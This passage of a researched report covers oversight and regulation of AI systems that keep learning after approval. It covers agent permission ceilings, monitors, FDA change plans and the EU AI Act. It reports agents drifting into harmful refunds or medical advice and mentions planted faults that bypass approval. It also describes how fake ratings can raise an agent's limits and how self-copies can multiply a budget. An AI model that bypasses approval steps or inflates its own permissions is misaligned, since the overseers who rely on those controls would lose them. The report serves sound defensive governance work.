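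In another series of flights, the engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Learning did help here, giving the aircraft a larger margin of stability than it had without the network. However, Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the weights kept changing as the pilot kept manoeuvring. A certificate for the weights at take-off would have been out of date before landing, whereas the limiter applied throughout. NASA later tested an improved network. The paper on that work, *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes the earlier design as promising for a destabilised aircraft but of little or no benefit for a stuck control surface.

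An aircraft suits this approach because its designers can express danger as speeds, angles and forces, and they already have software that can fly it safely. Some AI agents have rough equivalents of both. For example, the shop could monitor how much its assistant pays out per hour and switch to a fixed refund policy if the total rises too fast. A safe region is much harder to define for a conversation.

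### Limiting what an agent may do

Permissions let an AI agent do things such as send email, change files or spend money. Several proposals from 2026 address what should happen to these permissions when the agent learns.

Zhang and Zhang fix a ceiling when the user grants permission. Below the ceiling, the agent's active permissions can shrink at any time, but can grow only if there is suitable evidence, such as a good record. In their notation, $B$ is the set of effects under the ceiling and $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ is the set of permissions proposed at time $t$. The permissions actually in force are

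$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

which means only those that appear in both sets. Suppose the shop sets a ceiling of $100 per refund and starts its assistant at $20. After a good month, the assistant may earn $50. No record, however good, can take it above $100 unless the shop grants a new permission.

The grant also lists the kinds of change the agent can undergo without losing the permission, for example new notes but not new tools. The ceiling limits the damage, and the list ensures that the agent using the permission is still recognisably the one the user trusted.

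Earned permission is weaker protection when attackers can supply the good record. Fraudsters who rate the assistant could then help raise its limit from $20 to $100. Zhang and Zhang conclude that when an agent can produce the evidence itself, only the maximum limit holds against an attacker. Enforcing a lower limit requires outside evidence, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

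The paper proves that an agent's effects stay below the ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control sees every relevant action and never underestimates an action's effects. It doesn't measure how well this works in practice. The proof also doesn't cover harmful combinations of permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records without exceeding either permission.

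Copying an agent can multiply its permissions. If an agent that may spend $100 produces two improved versions of itself and each inherits the permission, they can spend $200 between them without either exceeding its own limit. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the versions have to divide whatever remains of the original budget. When a new version replaces an agent, the old version's permission ends the moment the new one starts. If the operator revokes an agent's permission, all its descendants lose theirs too, including any that were offline at the time, unless somebody independently grants them a new one.

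Zhu and Wang compared their rules with simpler ones on 32 constructed cases, 14 that should be allowed and 18 that should be refused. One simpler rule, which cancels permission whenever the agent's hash changes, refused every case and so got 18 right. Another, which keeps permission in place for the whole session, allowed every case and got 14 right. Checking each new version separately against a fixed ceiling got 29 right, but missed the copied budget and two cases of inherited permission. The full set of rules got all 32 right. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the correct answers, so the result shows that their program follows their rules, but not how often such cases arise in real use.

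*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) makes an agent's permission to act depend on evidence that still applies. A sound evaluation can stop applying because the agent has learned a new skill or because conditions have changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent tested in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, the agent may have to ask a person before each trade. A hash check would miss this change because the agent itself is the same.

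Every change in the agent's permissions advances a counter. If the agent gets approval for a trade while the counter is at 41, and the agent's trading limit falls before the trade leaves the queue, the counter moves to 42 and the system rejects the old approval. Shajari tested this method in a simulated trading system. The method can't help if nobody notices the change that should have advanced the counter.

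The simplest scheme ties an agent's credential to a hash of its configuration, so that the credential stops working when the configuration changes. Zhang and Zhang discuss a version that covers the agent's list of tools. They point out that an unchanged list is weak evidence that the agent hasn't changed, because a tool with the same name may now call different software on someone else's server. Some changes to the list may also be harmless, such as a minor update to one tool.

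*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) applies a stricter rule to skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular jobs. An agent can't edit a skill during a session without approval, and the log records every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An approved edit creates a new skill, which someone has to verify before the next session.

A skill's permissions depend on how thoroughly someone has checked it. If the skill is unverified, a person must approve every irreversible action. If a trusted reviewer has confirmed what the skill can do, the agent may take those actions without asking. Higher levels of verification require the skill to pass adversarial tests or, eventually, to come with a machine-checked proof.

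Metere also compares what an agent changed with the log of approved changes. In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison caught all 21,600 planted faults, such as a file deletion that bypassed the approval step, and raised no alarm in the 5,400 clean runs. It checks only the type of action and its target, so it would not detect harmful text that an agent wrote into the correct file.

### The problem of constant reapproval

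An assistant that has 50 conversations a day and writes a note after each one changes its state 50 times a day. If every change cancels its permissions, somebody has to renew them each time and will soon start to approve without reading, so the approval step would add delay but very little safety. Metere warns that people also approve without reading when they have to approve every irreversible action.

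The proposals differ in how they treat an ordinary note:

| Scheme | What cancels or reduces permission | Effect of a new note |
|---|---|---|
| Credential tied to a hash of the whole state | Any change | Cancels permission |
| Credential tied to the list of tools | A change in the list | None |
| Zhang and Zhang | A kind of change that the grant doesn't allow | None, if the grant allows notes |
| Zhu and Wang | Replacement, copying, rollback or revocation | None in the prototype, which hashes the rules for memory and not the notes |
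| Shajari | A change that affects the evidence or conditions behind the permission | Depends on the note |
| Metere | An edit to a skill | None, unless the agent turns the note into a skill |

Most of these schemes avoid constant reapproval by ignoring notes, which leaves a large gap. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent went wrong after it concluded in a note that refunds lead to good ratings. A grant covering all notes would have allowed this one, but the agent would have had to stop after its first conversation if the grant covered none.

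Shajari's approach is more selective because only relevant changes lead to a review. But a person or system has to recognise which changes are relevant. The note about refunds was an accurate observation that didn't mention permissions or tell the agent to do anything, so a reviewer could easily have classed it as harmless.

It may work better to require approval when the agent acts on what it has learned. Zhang and Zhang suggest tracking where remembered content came from and reviewing it before actions with serious consequences. The shop could let its assistant write any notes and issue refunds of up to $50 without review, but have a person approve larger refunds. If only two customers a day asked for more than $50, staff would make two decisions a day instead of 50, and both would be about actual payments.

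The shop would also need a limit on total refunds. Otherwise, an assistant that had learned to refund everybody could pay out $50 a thousand times. With a daily limit of $500, the shop could lose at most $500 a day before somebody noticed. Limits on accumulated effects are still underdeveloped. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists them as one of the two main unresolved gaps, along with enforcing permissions while an agent is running.

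Restrictions on actions give little protection when the harm comes from what the assistant says. The medical agent that suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot didn't spend money, change a file or use any tool. It needed only permission to answer patients, which every medical assistant must have. A vendor could have a second, frozen model check each answer before the patient sees it. That model's hash would be easy to verify, but the vendor would still have to test how often the model misses bad advice.

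## How regulators treat systems that change after approval

For some products, a regulator has the final say on which changes are acceptable, rather than the vendor or operator. A company usually can't sell a high-risk medical device or an airliner until an authority, or a body the authority recognises, has examined it. The approval covers the product as it was when examined. If the product is able to keep learning, the regulator can forbid learning in use, approve a plan that sets out the permitted changes in advance, or let the product change and monitor how well it works.

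### Forbidding learning in use

*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) reports that China does not allow medical AI to adapt itself while in clinical use. Manufacturers can still retrain a model and release it as a new version. Every hospital then runs a version that the manufacturer has tested, and an ordinary hash is enough to confirm that the deployed model matches it.

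US and European law leaves medical devices more room to learn after approval than manufacturers generally use. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI that changes, reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, meaning the model stays fixed until the manufacturer releases a validated update. By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

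Cost is one reason manufacturers lock these systems. Under current EU law, an update may count as a change that requires a new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, write that the paperwork and expense often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. One co-author works for Philips, which makes medical devices, so this is partly an industry view, though it fits what *AEGIS* reports.

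A locked model also becomes less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change, as Freyer and colleagues point out. A ban on learning therefore works best where the manufacturer can release approved updates often enough to keep up with these changes.

### Approving a plan of change

Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers seek approval for future changes together with the device itself by submitting a predetermined change control plan. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. A manufacturer without one can still apply separately for each significant change.

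FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
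- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The December 2024 version of FDA's guidance has the same parts and describes them in detail. The manufacturer should keep test data away from the people who train the model, and should explain what prevents anyone from adding or deleting data to influence it. Such a safeguard might have stopped the fraudsters who corrupted the shop's assistant with false ratings. The manufacturer should record any failure to meet the pass marks that it can't resolve, and should not install the change.

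The FDA also recommends testing each modified version against both the original device and the previous version. An auditor needs the same two comparisons to measure drift.

The guidance includes hypothetical examples of what a plan does and doesn't permit:

| Device | Planned change | What the manufacturer did | New application needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with almost no loss of sensitivity | Retrained the model and met both targets | No |
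| Patient monitor | The same | Found that the retrained model could also predict a crisis before it began, and wanted to advertise this | Yes |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for patients with one condition, tuned to each site | Retrained and tested the model as planned, then installed it only at the relevant sites | No |
| Ventilator software | The same | Had to use a different method of deciding what the right answer was | Yes |

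In the second example, the monitor has gained a useful ability and lost nothing. The manufacturer still has to apply for authorisation again, however well the monitor behaves, because FDA has not reviewed how to test predictions of the future. The change in the fourth example is also outside the plan, because the manufacturer made a planned change in a way the plan didn't cover.

These limits have legal force even though the guidance is only advice. A device that departs from its authorised plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA can ask a court to stop its sale or have it seized.

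For example, FDA authorised a change plan together with Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). The manufacturer made sure no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. The model was locked before and after the update.

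### Automatic changes and local changes

The FDA asks manufacturers to classify each planned change in two ways. A change is manual if a person has to review or decide something before it takes effect, and automatic if software installs it unaided. A change is global if every device on the market receives it, and local if it differs between sites or patients.

A manual, global change is a new version, like the Fibresolve update. Local changes make installations diverge from one another, and that divergence is hardest to control when the changes are also automatic.

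FDA recommends that a plan for local changes state which local factors or conditions justify a change, such as a patient group common at one hospital. Like any other plan, it should also state how often updates will happen, whether a person reviews them, and which test each change has to pass. FDA says that it will consider plans for automatic changes, but that these changes add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far the automatic updates can go.

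Local changes are especially hard to test because one site has few patients. Suppose an approved diagnostic program finds 92 percent of cases of a disease. A hospital retrains it locally and, over a year, the new version finds 38 of the hospital's 40 cases, or 95 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 83 to 99 percent, so the hospital can't tell whether the program has improved or become much worse. If a manufacturer instead installed one new version at 100 such hospitals and it found 3,800 of 4,000 cases, the manufacturer would know the detection rate to within about 0.7 percentage points.

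FDA usually recommends test data from several sites other than those that supplied the training data, which is a good way to find out whether a model works everywhere. This advice doesn't suit a model tuned to one hospital, because the model only has to work there. Data from other sites could make a change that improves the model at that hospital look harmful.

The device's labelling should also describe the version the user has, including any site-specific changes. If a program updated itself nightly at 500 hospitals, and every update noticeably altered its performance, the manufacturer would have to write 182,500 new descriptions a year. Software could write them, but doctors probably wouldn't read a new one every morning.

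Automatic, local learning is therefore possible under the US rules, but it appears to be rare or absent in authorised devices. FDA's ventilator example is hypothetical, and even in that example the manufacturer retrains and tests the model before installing it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan does not give a device blanket permission to learn autonomously.

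### Planned learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many industries. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and access to essential services, as well as AI in many regulated products. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling such a system and again after any "substantial modification".

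Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines "substantial modification", and *Update Opacity* (2026) breaks the definition down by type of change. A change is substantial if it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed, or if the provider didn't plan it at the first assessment and it affects whether the system meets the requirements. An unplanned update that doesn't affect compliance therefore doesn't need a new assessment, but the provider has to document it.

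The EU AI Act has a separate rule for systems that keep learning. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

The main uncertainty is how precise the description has to be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify this. For example, the provider of a hiring tool that learns from recruiters' decisions might write only that the tool "will adapt to each employer's preferences", which would cover almost anything it could learn. Or the provider might promise that the tool will never consider certain personal details and that its accuracy will stay above a stated level. The narrower description seems closer to the law's purpose, because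 nobody can meaningfully assess a change in performance that the provider hasn't described. But until regulators or courts settle the matter, providers can't be sure how much detail is enough.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on documenting fine-tuned models, notes that under Article 25, a third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. An employer that retrained the hiring tool for a new purpose could take on the duties of the company that built it, probably without the expertise to fulfil them.

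Providers also have to state in the instructions what level of accuracy users can expect. This is straightforward for a fixed model, but when each employer's copy learns separately, a single figure can describe at most an average or a guaranteed minimum.

Article 15(4) requires providers of learning systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system learns from next. Suppose 20 equally good people apply for a job, ten from each of two universities, and a hiring tool shows a recruiter six applicants from the first university and four from the second. The recruiter has no preference between the universities and invites half of each group to an interview, three from the first and two from the second. If the tool treats everyone who wasn't invited as rejected, it records a success rate of 30 percent for the first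 university and 20 percent for the second, and it will favour the first even more next time. The provider could break this loop by counting only the applicants the recruiter saw, which gives 50 percent for both universities.

None of the requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

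Medical devices fall under the later date, and their rules may change before then. The new regulation lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would introduce change plans into EU device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but note that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, so they still wouldn't cover a diagnostic model that keeps learning from whatever cases it receives. The proposal would also create regulatory sandboxes, where manufacturers and regulators could test adaptive devices together for a limited time. These tests could produce badly needed evidence about how such devices behave, although they can't be used to approve a product for general sale.

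### Aircraft, cars and banks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has approached learning cautiously. Its 2024 concept paper on AI covered only models frozen at the time of approval. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a new version of the concept paper in June 2026. In an overview for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) asks for configuration control (knowing exactly which version is installed) and for ways to detect changes in the data after deployment. The overview discusses model updates but not models that learn in service. A rule that required a frozen model would have prevented approval of NASA's experimental F-15, whose network learned in flight.

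UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for cars in the countries that apply it. An authority approves a type of vehicle, and the manufacturer gives the software relevant to each safety regulation an identification number, the RXSWIN. The manufacturer has to change this number when an update requires a new or extended approval. It also keeps records of which software versions belong to each number, with data for checking their integrity. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port, or get the software versions from the manufacturer if the car doesn't store the number.

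This numbering system works well for updates that a manufacturer issues. If a car learned from its own driver, however, its number would stay the same, because only the manufacturer assigns numbers. The inspector could use the number to identify the approval the car was sold under, but not to find out what the car had learned since.

In SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to validate models before use, review each one at least once a year, and validate material changes. This suits a credit model that a bank revises occasionally. But a fraud detector that updates every night goes through 365 versions between annual reviews, and each update may be too small to count as material even if the combined effect is large. Nagaraj proposed drift alarms partly to fill this gap.

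### Monitoring after release

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect information on how those systems perform in use and to report serious incidents. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, specifically cites systems that continue to learn as a reason for this requirement.

Incident reports are a poor way to detect gradual change. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a slow decline in a model's performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. If a program that used to miss 5 percent of tumours now misses 8 percent, each additional missed tumour looks like an ordinary error, and the change is noticeable only when someone adds up the errors.

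In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images, and took comments until 19 October. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency also recognises that these devices can change through their prompts, safeguards or the way they retrieve information, as well as through the underlying model.

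One of the paper's ideas is to assess a device's competence somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. The comparison suits a system that learns, since doctors also keep learning after they qualify. But colleagues and patients can often tell when a doctor's work declines, and an error one doctor learns doesn't appear in a thousand hospitals at once, as a device's could. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is a basis for discussion, not a statement of policy.

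### Proposals for systems that never stop learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current frameworks, including the EU AI Act, assume a clear line between developing a system and deploying it. This criticism is somewhat unfair to the Act, which has a specific rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. But that rule relies on an assessment made before release, so the criticism holds for any learning the provider couldn't foresee.

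Besides drift bounds, the initiative suggests that regulators could require developers to keep detailed logs of what a model learned, or to separate the parts that learn from the parts that produce safe behaviour. Regulators could also replace one-time approval with continuous certification, in which they see a model's behaviour in real time. The initiative says that none of these ideas is fully developed. Separation looks like the weakest on its own, since an adapter or a set of notes can undo the safe behaviour of a frozen model.

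It also recommends that evaluators report how long their results should remain valid. For example, a safety report on CodeBot could expire after 30 days, or as soon as CodeBot's drift passed a set limit. Such limits would be easy to introduce, because they change only what evaluators write and what customers can rely on. Choosing the period is hard, since nobody yet has much data on how quickly such results go out of date.

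*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) identifies a different weakness in current law. Some rules in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which is a rough measure of capability. If a model can gain abilities from its users, the computing power used before release becomes a less reliable measure. A small model used for two years in a pharmaceutical laboratory might become more capable in dangerous chemistry than a large, newly released one.

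Learning also makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate by using it. The agent caused the change but could hardly have foreseen or detected it. The developer understands such risks best but no longer controls the model. The software company knows both the model and the insurance industry and could have restricted what the model learned from agents, so there is a reasonable argument for making it pay at least part of the cost.

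### Cost, privacy and access

Wilf-Townsend expects regulators may want to examine individual copies of a model if they change meaningfully. This would take a lot of work, because one large company's installations can pass through millions of states in a year.

Sampling would cost much less. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* discusses failure-rate claims, which estimate how often future versions of a system will fail, and notes that neither the EU nor the FDA explicitly asks for them. A vendor could claim that at most 0.5 percent of its installations would fail a particular safety test at any time. If a regulator tested about 600 installations at random and none failed, it could be 95 percent confident that the claim was true on that day. But even if the claim were true, a vendor with 10,000 installations could have up to 50 faulty ones that the regulator couldn't identify, which may be tolerable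 for an assistant that writes shopping lists but not for a ventilator.

Continuous monitoring of individual copies also raises privacy concerns, as Wilf-Townsend notes. Update logs may reveal private conversations, but drift scores needn't involve them, so a regulator could receive the scores routinely and open the logs only after an incident or an unusually high score. Test answers can still reveal private information, for instance if an assistant mentions a note about its owner's illness, so the auditor should use questions unrelated to the owner.

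The third obstacle is access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says auditors would need continuing access to a model's training data, updates and current weights. Companies now usually give auditors much less, and they have trade secrets to protect. Auditors would need this access for as long as the system keeps learning, so a regulator would need permanent staff for work that used to end with an approval.

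How easily regulators can get access to the copies will depend on where the learning happens. If a company hosts every customer's copy in its own data centres, a regulator can inspect them all by dealing with that company. If the copies run on people's own computers or robots, the regulator would have to deal with millions of owners, most of whom couldn't run a safety test. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might then control how developers allow their models to change. For example, they could require developers to build in limits on what each copy can learn. Those limits would protect the public from accidental changes, but an owner with full control of the machine might be able to remove the limits.
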